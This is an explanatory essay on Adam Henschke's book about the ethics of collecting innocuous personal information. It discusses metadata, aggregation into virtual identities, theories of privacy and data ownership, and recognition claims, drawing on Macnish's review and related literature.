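# Adam Henschke's "Ethics in an Age of Surveillance": Personal Information and Virtual Identities

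## What problem does the book set out to solve?

*Ethics in an Age of Surveillance* (Cambridge University Press, 2017) is a work of applied philosophy about personal information, especially information too trivial for most people to guard. Adam Henschke, an ethicist at the Australian National University, asks how collecting such information can be a serious moral matter.

The book's question is part of a public argument about phone records, which the National Security Agency in the United States and the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain have collected on a vast scale. The records show which number called which, and when, but not what was said. Kevin Macnish (2018) begins his review of *Ethics in an Age of Surveillance* in *Ethics & International Affairs* with the usual defence of the agencies. Their supporters describe the records as "at once innocuous and highly valuable",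 arguing that people lose no significant privacy and that the agencies could not map terrorist networks without the data. Amnesty International and Privacy International were among the groups that rejected this defence and took GCHQ to the European Court of Human Rights.

The defence's two claims, that the data are harmless and that they are valuable, are logically consistent because the first is about a single record and the second is about the whole collection. An analyst learns almost nothing from one record, but can work out from the collection who belongs to which group and when somebody's habits changed. Defenders go wrong when they assume that the collection is harmless because each record is. If analysts can learn enough from the database to pick out a terrorist, they can also learn a good deal about everyone else in it, so the triviality of each entry no longer settles whether they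 should be allowed to do so.

Henschke found the same pairing in Australian politics. In March 2015, in The Conversation's *Benign and powerful*, he examined remarks by the prime minister, Tony Abbott, in support of a bill that would require telecommunications companies to keep such records. Abbott warned that going without the law would be "a form of unilateral disarmament" in the face of criminals. He then compared the records to the front of an envelope, with its address, sender and date stamp, and said that reading the letter inside would still require a warrant. Henschke calls this a rhetorical contradiction, a term he takes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had noticed that enthusiasts promoted nanotechnology as both familiar and revolutionary.

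He accepted that the records can be a powerful tool for the police, and he did not conclude that Australia should reject the bill. But he worried that officials who think the data indispensable will use it whenever they can, and that if they also think it harmless, they will use it without much care. The bill became law, and since 13 October 2015 Australian providers have had to keep the records for two years. Within weeks of that date, Mittelstadt (2015) criticised the requirement in *Government "only" retaining online metadata still presents a privacy risk*.

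Work on the book began before that debate. Henschke traces it to late 2006, when he was studying in Linköping, Sweden, and had what he calls the "tiny idea, that identity and information may have some relation". He did most of the research for a doctorate at Charles Sturt University's Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics, with John Weckert as his main supervisor, and later turned the dissertation into a book at the Australian National University's National Security College.

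That university's repository holds Henschke's text under embargo until 31 December 2037. Any account of the argument from open sources must therefore rely on the front matter, the chapter headings, the reference list, Macnish's review and the articles in which Henschke made parts of the argument himself. For many sections of the book, only the heading is public.

### The terms

Henschke asks, among other questions, what makes information personal, and he gives this question its own section in chapter 7. Personal information is information that relates to a particular person, but people disagree about how to apply that definition. Australian privacy law protects information "about an individual" whom someone has identified or could reasonably identify, and Salinger Privacy (2016), a consultancy, points out that both parts of this wording can be challenged. One such challenge, Grubb v Telstra,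 had reached the full bench of the Federal Court by August 2016. A phone record could cause this kind of dispute because it can be read as information about a customer or about how a network operates.

Innocuous information is information that seems too trivial to matter on its own. Allhoff and Henschke (2018), in *The Internet of Things*, discuss a case involving both intimate and seemingly trivial information. In 2016 a woman in the United States sued the maker of an internet-connected sex toy after learning that the company was collecting users' preferred settings, the dates and times of use, and the email addresses of registered owners. The settings are plainly intimate. Connected devices of every kind transmit data like dates and times of use all day, and Allhoff and Henschke hold that these too are morally significant.

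Metadata is data about a communication or a record, as opposed to its content. For a phone call, it includes the two numbers, the time, the length and often the location of the handset. Much of its appeal to investigators is that it comes in regular fields, which a computer can sort and match far more easily than it can interpret speech. Online, metadata is harder to distinguish from content. *Only the envelope*, an academic article on the Australian debate, describes the television interview in which the government first explained its plan. Abbott counted web-browsing history as metadata, although it is content, and the mistake later had to be corrected.

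Metadata and innocuous information overlap, but they are not the same. The time of a call to a pizzeria is both. A record of a call to a suicide helpline is also metadata, but it is hardly innocuous, even without the content of the conversation. Henschke takes on the call to the pizzeria, which is the hard case for moral theory.

Aggregation means combining separate pieces of information so that they reveal more together than each does alone. Allhoff and Henschke use the stock example of the American retailer Target, as does Macnish. Target's analysts noticed that women on its baby registry bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and that many pregnant customers stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first twenty weeks. Most people wouldn't much mind others knowing that they had bought a bottle of lotion, but from a run of such purchases Target inferred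 that one customer was pregnant and mailed her offers for baby goods. She was still at school, and her family learned of the pregnancy from the mailing. Henschke uses the term "virtual identity" for the picture of a person that aggregation produces.

### Three obstacles

Most people feel that something has gone wrong in the Target case, but it is harder to say what, because each step looks permissible by the standards people ordinarily apply. Chapter 1 has a section called "Personal Information and the Failure of Simple Ethical Theories", and the subheadings in a library's catalogue entry for the book name three difficulties. The text under those subheadings is not openly available, so the example used here to explain the difficulties is not Henschke's. At 7.42 on a Tuesday evening, a phone in Canberra calls a number in Melbourne for three minutes. The phone company stores a record of the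 call and passes a copy to a government agency, as it does with every other call that day.

The first difficulty appears under the subheading "The Problem: Breaking Information Down". A familiar way to judge whether someone may collect a piece of information is to ask how sensitive it is. Medical files and love letters are sensitive, but the Tuesday record consists of two numbers, a time and a duration, none of which is secret. A year of records has more rows but the same columns, so anyone who judges it row by row will reach the same verdict each time. This reasoning treats the moral weight of a collection as the sum of the weights of its items, so if each item weighs nothing, a million items also weigh nothing.

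Weighing each record separately still fails if every record gets some tiny weight above zero. The total would grow with the number of records, but a thousand records from a thousand strangers would weigh as much as a thousand records from one woman's phone, even though the second set exposes somebody in a way that the first does not. The method leaves out how the records relate to one another, which is what matters. Macnish similarly reports Henschke's view that collecting trivial data seems benign to anyone who treats each piece of information in isolation, but that the collectors combine the pieces.

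The next subheading is "The Problem of Involvement: Beyond Simple Autonomy Claims". Autonomy is a person's authority over their own life, and people who appeal to it usually complain that somebody interfered without consent. It is not obvious where the interference lies in the Tuesday call. The caller chose to ring Melbourne and got through, and nobody lied to her or threatened her. The company produced the record while connecting the call. She took no step to create it and may not know that it exists. Allhoff and Henschke later describe connected devices in much the same way, as gathering personal information without the user "necessarily being actively involved". It is uncertain whether the 2017 heading uses "involvement" in quite this sense, but the difficulty is real either way, because anyone who complains that a choice was overridden has to identify that choice.

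Allhoff and Henschke give good reasons to doubt that she gave informed consent, even if, as a defender of the practice will say, she chose it by accepting the company's terms. Informed consent, a standard that medicine developed and other fields have since borrowed, requires more than agreement. A patient need not understand the molecular action of a drug but should know that it may cause nausea, and can question the doctor. Licence agreements are too long and technical for most users to read, and too generic to fit any particular user's situation. Nobody is available to answer questions about them, and a customer who objects to a clause often has no real alternative to accepting it.

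Bad consent seems to explain why the collection was wrong, but the problem would remain even if the company explained itself perfectly. Suppose it tells the caller in plain words that it will store the time, the length and the two numbers of tonight's call. She understands, and very likely doesn't mind. But to decide, she would need to know what someone could infer from this record combined with several thousand others, including records of calls she has not yet made. No description of the single record contains that information, and perhaps nobody has it when she makes the call. Better consent forms would help with many things, but they cover one piece of information at a time, and the problem arises when the pieces are combined.

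The remaining subheading is "The Problem of Insignificance: Beyond Simple Consequentialism". Consequentialists judge an act by its effects. Storing the Tuesday record has no detectable bad effect, since deleting it would leave the caller no better off and barely change the agency's picture of her. The record also has a small chance of helping an investigator one day, so a consequentialist would keep it. The same reasoning applies to each further record, so an agency can assemble the entire database without ever doing anything a consequentialist would condemn.

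The calculation is uneven because the agency weighs the benefits of the whole database against the harm of a single entry, and one record does almost nothing to catch a terrorist either. This repeats the Abbott pairing as a comparison of benefits and harms.

Philosophers have discussed versions of this puzzle for decades. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Jonathan Glover imagines a hundred bandits and a hundred villagers, each villager with a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice the effect of any single bandit, but the village still goes hungry. Derek Parfit worked through related cases in *Reasons and Persons*. Henschke's reference list includes both works, along with Samantha Brennan's "Moral Lumps", but we can't tell from the list alone how he uses them.

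A consequentialist can respond by assessing the practice of collecting rather than each individual act. The word "simple" in the subheading suggests that Henschke doesn't object to this. But it doesn't explain what the harm is. In the beans example, everybody knows that the total harm is the villagers' hunger. A defender of collecting phone records can agree that we should look at the whole database and still ask how it harms a woman who never finds out that she is in it. To answer, Henschke needs an account of what aggregated information is and how it bears on the person it concerns, and he spends most of the book developing one.

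### Structure and scope

The book has three parts. The first, "Surveillance Technologies and Ethical Vacuums", introduces the problem and then discusses privacy and property, the two ideas people invoke when they feel wronged by data collection. The second, "Identity and Information", leaves ethics aside for almost a hundred pages. Macnish, who finds this part the most technical, says that Henschke combines recent neuroscience with the work of Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, to explain what data are and how people use them to form views of themselves and others. The third, "Ethical Importance of Information", returns to the moral question, with chapters on metadata and personal information, on the claims of individuals and on institutions, followed by a conclusion. Chapters 2 to 9 each open with a case and return to it at the end. The cases include closed-circuit television,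 wearable health trackers and Edward Snowden, who leaked documents on American surveillance in 2013.

The drawback of this order is that a reader who wants to know whether bulk collection is wrong must first get through chapters on perception and meaning. But the order follows from the diagnosis. If ordinary moral theories go wrong because they consider information in the wrong units, correcting them requires examining those units rather than listing more harms.

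The publisher says the book offers "an ethically robust solution to design surveillance technologies", and the conclusion has a section on value-sensitive design, the practice of building moral values into a technology as it is designed. Macnish reads the book as more modest. He says Henschke does not construct a full theory of the ethics of surveillance, which would have to cover who may watch whom, for what reasons, on whose authority and with how much harm to bystanders. Henschke's chapter on institutions does weigh harms against benefits, to judge by its headings, but his central aim is the narrower one of explaining why collecting apparently trivial information is morally relevant at all. Someone persuaded by the explanation would agree that the Tuesday record needs a justification once it sits in a database with all the others, but could still disagree with Henschke, or with Abbott,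 about whether fighting crime provides one.

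## How can harmless pieces of information add up to something serious?

According to Macnish, Henschke grants that collecting trivial data would be harmless if each piece were isolated and had no meaning except what people impose on it. Henschke's account of how such data can add up to something serious depends on how the pieces get their meaning. Allhoff and Henschke refer readers to pages 126 to 198 of the book for the details, which include the chapters on information, its relation to identity, and why it matters morally.

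### From data to meaning

Chapter 5 has sections on data, syntax, semantics and knowledge, in that order. Only the headings are public, but their order matches Luciano Floridi's definition of information as data that are well formed and meaningful. Henschke's reference list includes eight of Floridi's works.

A datum is at bottom a difference, such as a mark on a blank page or a pulse on a quiet line. When the phone in Canberra rings Melbourne, the network registers many such differences and stores them as digits, among them 1942. Rules of order, or syntax, give those digits a place. In the field for times they stand for 7.42 in the evening, while in another field they could be the end of a phone number. The record becomes meaningful when somebody who knows the format can interpret it: this phone rang that one at 7.42. Floridi adds a condition that other philosophers dispute, which is that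 the content must also be true. A record with the wrong number in it would then be misinformation, which is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. (The ducks come from another philosopher, Fred Dretske.)

The phone record has a meaning even though nobody intended to communicate anything by it. Paul Grice's 1957 article "Meaning", which is also in the reference list, distinguishes two senses of the word. In the first sense, spots mean measles, and if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. In the second sense, a sentence means something because speakers use it to convey a thought, and they can use it to lie. What people say on the phone has the second kind of meaning, and a guarded caller can choose her words. The time and length of the call are more like the spots, because every call has them however careful the caller is.

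### What the observer already knows

The Tuesday record can be well formed, meaningful and true, and still be trivial. How much more an observer can learn from it depends on what the observer already knows. Dretske built this into a definition in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), also in the list. A signal carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and the receiver's prior knowledge, but less than 1 given the prior knowledge alone.

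Dretske's example is a game with four shells and a peanut under one of them. Two people watch somebody turn over the third shell, which is empty. One of them has already seen that the first two are empty, so she now knows the peanut is under the fourth. The other learns only that it isn't under the third. They learned different amounts from the same event, but neither imposed a meaning on it, since the peanut really is under the fourth shell. This gives Henschke's side a reply to the view of information as atoms, because meaning can depend on what an observer already knows without the observer choosing it.

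Allhoff and Henschke describe a case that works the same way. David Petraeus, the American general, had an affair with his biographer, Paula Broadwell. They communicated by leaving drafts in a shared Gmail account, which creates less data than sending messages. Investigators had the times of the connections and the IP addresses, which indicate where somebody went online. They also knew, for example, which hotel Broadwell was staying in on a given night. By matching the connection records with the hotel stays, they learned far more than they could have from the addresses alone.

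Observers also interpret evidence using expectations that are not knowledge. The reference list includes a good deal of psychology on this, such as Keith Payne's 2001 experiments, in which hurried participants were more likely to mistake a hand tool for a gun after glimpsing a Black face than after glimpsing a white one. Dretske's *k* covers only what the receiver knows, so it can't describe the expectations that misled these participants.

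Henschke came to the subject partly through genetics. In *Did you just say what I think you said?* (2010), which he acknowledges as a source of early ideas for the book, he warned that experts from different fields can use one word for different concepts without noticing. He distinguished three concepts of the gene, three kinds of information, and four concepts of identity: numeric, character, group and essentialised. DNA from a crime scene can illustrate the four, if we take the names in their ordinary senses. It may show that the defendant is the person who was there (numeric), or that his ancestors came from a certain region (group). It may also support a weak prediction about his temperament (character). Someone who concludes from that prediction that he was born violent is treating it as his essence (essentialised). Henschke called this kind of slide between concepts "concept creep"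 and argued that it can have serious ethical consequences.

That article is about ambiguous words, which a definition can clarify. The book needs a stronger idea, because people who agree on every definition can still draw different conclusions from the same fact. Chapter 5 opens with the case of an "aggression gene", and the reference list includes the 1993 study in which Han Brunner and colleagues linked a mutation to impulsive violence among the men of one Dutch family. A biochemist may see such a mutation as the cause of a missing enzyme. A judge may see it as a reason for a shorter sentence, because the defendant had less control over himself, or for a longer one, because he is likely to reoffend.

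Chapter 6 adds that identity and information shape each other, which Henschke calls the identity/information dyad, or pair. His headings include "Information Forms Identity", "Identity Forms Information" and the phrase "Mutual Causation". The chapter's case concerns the operators of closed-circuit television, but the argument under these headings is not public, so the following illustration is not his. An operator sees a young man stop beside a row of parked cars and takes him for a possible thief. She turns a second camera on him. When he bends to tie a shoelace, she thinks he is trying a door handle. This new information seems to confirm the identity that led her to look for it.

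If each shapes the other, which comes first seems, for Henschke, to depend on the purpose of the inquiry. Allhoff and Henschke later cite pages 174–75, where he sets out the parts of the dyad, for the idea that people can divide up an inquiry differently according to their purposes or "explanatory priorities". Someone investigating prejudice in the control room would start from the operator's idea of the young man, while someone investigating where cameras are placed would start from the footage. That is sensible advice about explanation, but it doesn't help anyone tell a fair inference from a self-reinforcing loop.

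### The coffee machine and the shower

Allhoff and Henschke imagine a home with an internet-connected coffee machine that runs once each morning. One Friday it runs twice, and the smart shower is also used more than usual. An observer might guess from the two records that the resident met someone at a bar the night before.

Either sign alone is weak evidence, since people also have a second coffee after a bad night and a long shower after a run. As an invented example, take 2,000 such homes on a Friday morning, 100 of which had an overnight guest. Suppose the coffee machine runs twice in 80% of homes with a guest and 10% of homes without one, and the shower gets extra use at the same rates. The coffee machine then runs twice in 80 homes with a guest and 190 without, so an observer who sees only the coffee log should put the chance of a guest at 80 in 270, or about 30%. The shower log alone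 gives the same figure. If the two signs are otherwise unrelated, both appear in 64 homes with a guest and 19 without, so an observer who sees both logs should put the chance at 64 in 83, or about 77%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the signs are otherwise unrelated. But a resident who has been out running in the cold may want both a long shower and more coffee. If the two signs occur together in 5% of homes without a guest, rather than 1%, the chance of a guest falls to about 40%. An observer who has only this home's logs can't tell which figure is right.

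Allhoff and Henschke then ask what an observer could learn if the same thing happened every Friday. The repetition makes it nearly certain that there is a pattern, which rules out one-off explanations like a cold or an early visit from a plumber. The resident may still have a regular lover, have a teenage child who stays on Thursdays under a custody agreement, or belong to a running club. An observer who happens to know that the resident has no children and hates running can narrow the possibilities, while an engineer at the coffee company may look at the same log and suspect a faulty switch.

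The Target pregnancy case is a commercial example. Macnish notes that Charles Duhigg reported it in the *New York Times* in February 2012, and Henschke's reference list includes Kashmir Hill's *Forbes* article from the same month. Purchases of lotion and supplements suggested an earlier stage of pregnancy. In the account Allhoff and Henschke quote, a customer who suddenly bought a lot of scent-free soap and extra-big bags of cotton balls, plus hand sanitisers and washcloths, was probably close to her delivery date.

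The prior knowledge came from Target's baby registry. Women who signed up had told Target that they were expecting, so the analysts could see what pregnant customers buy and look for the same purchases among other customers. The schoolgirl's shopping became revealing because of what other women had disclosed, and she could not have prevented that by keeping her own pregnancy secret. Allhoff and Henschke point out that paying cash would have made her purchases harder to link, but that this would never occur to most customers.

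The story is famous because Target was right. A family that received baby coupons by mistake would probably have thrown them away, so the anecdote doesn't show how often the company guessed wrong.

### Virtual identity and the data double

People can aggregate information without learning about anyone in particular. For example, an engineer who adds up all the calls made in Canberra on a Tuesday evening learns how busy the network was. When the result is a picture of a particular person, that picture is a virtual identity. It can outlast the information it was made from, since a shop can delete every receipt and keep the label "pregnant". Allhoff and Henschke say that such pictures can become as revealing as the information gathered in medicine, and that regulators may need to adapt the rules on medical data to cover connected devices. A rule that protected only what patients tell their doctors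 would not have covered the Target case, where no doctor was involved.

Floridi (2005) had reached a similar view by a different argument in *The ontological interpretation of informational privacy*. He pictures four students sharing a house. The thinner the walls, the less work it takes for one student to learn about the others, and the less privacy each can have. He calls the forces that resist the flow of information "ontological friction". He also borrows a definition of anonymity as the "noncoordinability of traits". On this definition, a woman in a large city is anonymous even though hundreds of people see her every day, because nobody can put together what they have all seen. Databases make it easy to coordinate traits by aggregating information.

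Floridi suggests that each person is constituted by their information, so that a breach of privacy is a form of aggression towards their personal identity. Henschke's phrase "mutual causation" suggests a looser tie, because we don't ordinarily say that a thing causes what it is made of. The looser claim is easier to believe because it doesn't imply that a phone company removes a small part of a customer when it deletes a record of her call.

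As a description, the virtual identity is not new. Macnish objects that surveillance scholars already had a name for it, the "data double". Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson used the term in "The Surveillant Assemblage" (2000) for what results when systems break people down into separate flows of data and reassemble the flows into doubles that institutions can inspect and target. This fairly describes what Target later did. Henschke's list includes neither of them, nor the sociologist Gary Marx, who had written about kinds of personal information well before Henschke's book came out, in *Varieties of Personal Information as Influences on Attitudes Toward Surveillance* (2006), a chapter in a volume that Haggerty and Ericson edited.

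Henschke's account of data, prior knowledge and meaning is more useful as part of an explanation. Haggerty and Ericson treat the accuracy of a data double as largely unimportant, since institutions value it for how well it helps them sort people. That explains why a shop would build one, but it doesn't answer someone who insists that buying a bottle of lotion reveals nothing important. Henschke's account can answer them by showing how an important truth about a woman's body can follow from facts about her shopping. He seems to have taken most of the account's materials from other philosophers, and his contribution is to apply them to the moral question.

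The account is harder to apply to pictures that nobody looks at. In *Privacy, the Internet of Things and State Surveillance* (2020), Henschke considered systems that handle personal information and affect people's lives without any human operator in direct contact with the information. He concluded that such a system does not necessarily violate interpersonal privacy, though it may violate a political notion of privacy if a state uses it for surveillance. If what a purchase means depends on what an observer knows, the account also needs to explain who the observer is when software chooses the addresses for a mailing. One could reply that the correlations analysts drew from the registry take the place of an observer's knowledge. But then the coupons can arrive without anyone having understood anything about the customer, and Haggerty and Ericson's interest in what institutions do with a double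 seems the better guide.

### Single records and false pictures

If the harm lies in the whole, a collector may claim to be innocent because it took only one piece. Henschke's published view is that the single piece already matters morally. Allhoff and Henschke call even the times and dates of a device's use "morally significant", and Macnish reports that the harm comes from surveillance that "allows for the creation of virtual identities". That claim rests on what the collection makes possible. A familiar reply to such arguments in the abortion debate is that a potential president does not yet command the army. By the same reasoning, a record that could become part of a revealing picture is not yet revealing.

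The coffee example suggests a better answer, though Henschke is not known to give it. The coffee log raised the chance of a guest from 5% to 30%, and the shower log then raised it to 77%. The shower log seems to reveal more, but whichever log comes second produces the larger jump. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the collector can join an item to others, and intends to, than to ask which item caused the harm. A shop assistant may remember that a girl bought lotion, but a company that files the purchase under her card number has made it easy to add the next piece of information about her. She could reasonably object to that from the first purchase. Removing the card number would help, but it would not always be enough, since the investigators in the Petraeus case could use hotel stays to join their records.

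Suppose the picture is false and the schoolgirl was not pregnant. Macnish attributes two claims to Henschke: that virtual identities convey highly personal information, and that they can affect people's life chances without their knowledge or control. Only the first requires the picture to be accurate, because nobody can reveal a pregnancy that doesn't exist. A father who infers from the coupons that his daughter is pregnant will confront her whether or not she is, and to convince him that she isn't, she may have to disclose private information such as a test result or her sexual history. False pictures are also harder to guard against than true ones, because people can't foresee what others will get wrong about them. However, she can sometimes correct a mistake, whereas she couldn't make her family forget a real pregnancy.

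Floridi's stricter definitions fit this case badly. If information must be true, a false profile contains misinformation, and if people are constituted by their information, the false profile is no part of the person it describes. It is then hard to see how building one could be aggression towards that person's identity. The dyad fits better, because a false idea of someone can produce true records. An operator who follows the same young man every week will eventually see him drop litter or climb a fence, and will log it. Her colleague on the next shift, who has only the log, will read an accurate list of small offences and conclude that he is a troublemaker, without seeing how many other people did the same things while the cameras were on him.

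## What claims do people have over information about themselves?

Someone who learns that a company has compiled a profile of her might complain that it invaded her privacy, took something of hers, or treated her as a label. Henschke has a section on each complaint in chapter 8, titled "Privacy Claims", "Ownership Claims" and "Basic Recognition Claims". He discusses privacy and property at length in chapters 2 and 3.

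### Privacy as several things

Many philosophers have looked for a single definition of privacy. William Parent, in a 1983 article that Henschke lists, defined it as the condition in which other people do not possess undocumented personal knowledge about you. For Parent, a fact is personal if most people in your society would not want it widely known about themselves, or if you are especially sensitive about it. A call to a pizzeria is not personal in this sense for most callers, so by his definition an agency that stores records of such calls does not reduce their privacy, however many it stores. Macnish reports that Henschke bypasses the traditional debate for this sort of reason, because he thinks its focus on a single concept left it "unable to recognise the moral weight of innocuous personal information".

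That is fair to Parent but not to everyone who offered a single definition. In 1967, Alan Westin defined privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and how far others learn about them. This covers a pizza order as well as an illness. But it also covers the neighbour who notices you putting out the bins, and it provides no way to tell which cases matter. So the older definitions may have failed because they set the wrong limits on what counts as private, or set none, rather than because each offered only one concept.

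Henschke instead takes a pluralist view of privacy. Allhoff and Henschke cite his privacy chapter for the view that "privacy" refers to "a suite of related, but separable, concepts", with descriptive and normative components. For example, a burglar hiding in a locked cellar has privacy in a descriptive sense, but whether he has a right to it is a normative question.

Daniel Solove, an American legal scholar, offers a way to unify such a suite. In *Understanding Privacy* (2008), he borrows Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance: members of a family can look alike without all sharing any one feature. He starts from the things people complain about and sorts sixteen problems into four groups: collecting information, processing it, spreading it, and intruding on people's lives and decisions. Blackmail and peeping through a window are both on the list, though they have little in common. The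 list also includes aggregation, a form of processing, so a company can create a privacy problem by combining pieces of information even if it was entitled to collect each one.

Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2009) explains why the same fact can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another. Every social setting has norms about who may share what information, about whom, with whom and on what terms. If a patient tells her doctor how much she drinks, the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. Nissenbaum calls respect for such norms contextual integrity. These norms apply even to facts that aren't secret, so people can have privacy claims over what they do in the street. Chapter 2 of Henschke's book includes a case of "privacy in public" about two people called Kate and Karl, but only its heading is openly available.

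In *Information Technology, Privacy, and the Protection of Personal Data*, the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven (2009) does not rely on a definition of privacy. He asks why we should protect personal data, just as one might ask why we should protect nuclear reactors, babies or bird sanctuaries, and gives four moral reasons. One is to prevent harm. The Nazis used the Netherlands' well-organised population register to find and deport Jews, and it would be strange to call that a violation of their privacy. Another is fairness in the market, because a shopper who buys a coffee also hands over commercially valuable information, often without realising it and seldom with any power to bargain.

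Van den Hoven's third reason comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that advantages in one sphere of life should not bring advantages in another, as when money buys votes. Information also belongs in particular spheres, so people would object to a librarian who recommended a low-fat cookbook after seeing their cholesterol results, even if the advice did them good. The last reason is moral autonomy, people's capacity to shape their own lives and present themselves as they see fit, without others deciding who they are. Van den Hoven thinks that liberals and communitarians can agree on all of these reasons except moral autonomy, which depends on a liberal view of the self.

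Macnish, who sees problems with Solove, Nissenbaum and van den Hoven, objects that Henschke treats all three almost entirely positively. Macnish doesn't name the problems in his review, but van den Hoven had raised one with Nissenbaum's work in a volume co-edited by John Weckert, Henschke's doctoral supervisor. Van den Hoven complains that Nissenbaum never explains what fixes the boundary of a context, and that without such an account the idea is "practically empty". This criticism matters for phone records because people who disagree about bulk collection also disagree about the context. A customer may think she gave her number to the phone company for billing, while a minister may think that helping the police has always been part of running a telephone network.

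Van den Hoven's remedy is to draw up permissions case by case. In a hospital, for example, the janitor may not print patient records, and a nurse may not change lab results. This works where somebody has the authority to settle the list, which the customer and the minister lack. The three thinkers also disagree about the word "privacy." Solove keeps it as an umbrella term, while van den Hoven thinks its central place in the debate obscures practical solutions.

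According to Macnish, Henschke's theory centres on information and secrecy, which suits his purpose but is not a complete account of privacy. For example, it would not cover the freedom to use contraception without government interference, which American courts have also treated as a matter of privacy. A pluralist can accept that gap because he doesn't expect one account to cover everything. The emphasis on secrecy is harder to defend, since the call to the pizzeria was never a secret and Nissenbaum's approach is attractive because it doesn't require secrecy.

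In the National Security College's *From secrecy to dignity* (2019), Henschke and his colleagues report that Australians are coming to think of privacy less as secrecy and more as control over information and maintaining dignity. Campus Morning Mail's *Protecting peoples' data* names the other authors as Ryan Young, Maia Gould and Hannah Smith. They found that people are generally happy to share information if the organisation keeps their trust. People worry about harm, but also about the injustice of using information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. This second worry is close to van den Hoven's point about spheres. The researchers advise departments to keep to the original purpose and, where they can, to share relevant extracts rather than entire data sets.

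They also found that the public typically trusts governments with personal data more than it trusts companies, and that social media companies are among the least trusted. APO's *Adam Henschke*, a policy library's page on his work, adds that trust in governments with personal data has held steady while trust in government generally has fallen. Such findings help a department predict which uses of data will cause an outcry, but they can't show that the public is right to be relaxed about the others.

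### Who owns the footage?

People often say "that's my data", as if a company had taken their property. John Locke's theory of property is the obvious place to look for support. In the *Two Treatises of Government*, he argues that we own ourselves and therefore our labour. Someone who gathers acorns under an oak mixes her labour with them and makes them hers, at least where enough and as good remains for others. Locke adds that a master owns the turf his servant has cut.

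Henschke tests ownership on closed-circuit television, though the details of his case are not public. Suppose a supermarket's camera films a man and a woman arguing. The woman did no work on the recording. A contractor installed the camera and a guard pointed it, both on the supermarket's behalf. Locke claims the turf his servant cuts as his own, and by the same reasoning the supermarket owns the film. The woman might reply that there would have been nothing to film without her, but an oak doesn't own its acorns just because they wouldn't exist without it. Locke's argument therefore seems to favour the watcher, which is the opposite of what most people who appeal to data ownership want.

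According to Macnish, Henschke himself objects that Locke lacks "a clear mechanism to justify why something like first occupancy could be sustained" for data. First occupancy is the rule that whoever first takes an unowned thing may keep it. The rule makes sense for acorns because only one person can have them at a time. But the supermarket can keep its film while the police and the guard's brother-in-law each have a copy, so being first does much less to settle who has a claim to it.

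The philosopher Francis Cheneval still defends the Lockean argument, holding that Locke's theory implies that people own personal data about themselves. Mainz (2021), in *I Know What You'll Do Next Summer*, replies that this defence leads to a dilemma. The title of another article by Mainz, "But Anyone Can Mix Their Labor", summarises the supermarket's case.

In the *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel instead argues that people need property because a will that never takes hold of anything outside itself has no real existence in the world. He too uses first occupancy to decide who gets what. Macnish says that Henschke passes over this and builds on "something of an afterthought of Hegel's", the idea that nobody should be denied the chance to possess what would let them realise their individuality.

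Jeremy Waldron's *The Right to Private Property* (1988), which Henschke lists, contrasts Locke's view that a property right arises from something a particular person did with Hegel's view that everyone has an interest in owning property simply as a person. Hegel's view helps Henschke because it means the woman in the car park doesn't need to have made anything to have a claim.

Hegel's argument supports a right to own property, but not a right to own any particular thing. A woman filmed in a supermarket car park may own a house, a car and a piano, and so have all the property the argument requires, without owning any of the film. Henschke needs a further premise, that people can't fully realise themselves as individuals while others control the information that shapes how the world sees them. His account of virtual identities gives this some support. The premise looks weak when applied to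 ten seconds of film, and much stronger if the supermarket links a year of her visits, infers that her marriage is failing and tells a lender. In that case, though, she needs a say over how others use the combined information, and owning the film is an indirect way to get it.

The man beside the car raises another difficulty, because the footage is about him too. Suppose he hit her and she wants the police to have the film. If they both own it and each has a veto, he can block her. We would need a rule about whose interest should prevail, and that rule would settle the question that ownership was supposed to settle. Cropping him out wouldn't reliably solve the problem. Van den Hoven points out that the statement "Y is in restaurant A" at a certain time seems to be only about Y, but anyone who knows that X was there at the same time also learns something about X. Similarly, the person in Melbourne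 at the other end of the phone call from Canberra had as good a claim to the record as the caller.

Mainz explains that advocates of data ownership hope it would protect privacy better and let ordinary people share the profits that now go to technology companies. The right to sell data makes these aims conflict, because someone who sells a record gives up control of it. She also cannot price what it will reveal once the buyer combines it with other records. Van den Hoven would allow the trade but constrain the flow of data so that the market is transparent and fair.

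Selling personal information is especially awkward for a Hegelian. Hegel thought that people can give up their possessions because these are external to them, but can't give up what makes them persons, such as their freedom of will or their religion. If information belongs to the woman because her individuality depends on it, it seems she can't sell it. One solution is to divide ownership into parts. A. M. Honoré, in an essay that Henschke lists, identified eleven elements of ownership, including the right to use a thing, the right to income from it and the power to transfer it. The woman could then have a right to prevent certain uses of her information without a right to sell it. This is sensible, but her remaining property right closely resembles a privacy claim.

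### Basic recognition

Chapter 8, *On Individuals* (2017), gives about three pages each to privacy claims and ownership claims, and about seven to "basic recognition claims". Only the heading of that last section is public, but Henschke's reference list includes two works that use "recognition" in different ways. In "The Politics of Recognition", Charles Taylor argues that people form their identities partly through how others see them, so a demeaning picture of them can injure them. In "Two Kinds of Respect", Stephen Darwall distinguishes esteem for someone's achievements from recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person. A teacher owes recognition respect even to a lazy pupil. Henschke may mean something like Darwall's idea, since the word "basic" would suit it, but that is a guess.

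In an argument that may be related, van den Hoven quotes Bernard Williams, who wrote that we should not regard a person as "the surface to which a certain label can be applied" but should try to see the world, including the label, from that person's point of view. A bank's file may correctly describe a man as heavily in debt but leave out that he borrowed to pay for his brother's treatment. Van den Hoven thinks no file could capture how someone understands his own life, and he asks those who keep files to be modest about what they know.

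A claim of this kind covers cases that are hard to explain in terms of privacy or property. The young man whom the camera operators followed was in a public street, the log of his small offences was accurate, and he didn't obviously own it. He can still object when somebody treats the log as all there is to know about him. How much he can demand is less clear. A bank with a million applicants can't get to know each of them, but it could let an applicant explain his debts before rejecting him.

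### The fitness tracker

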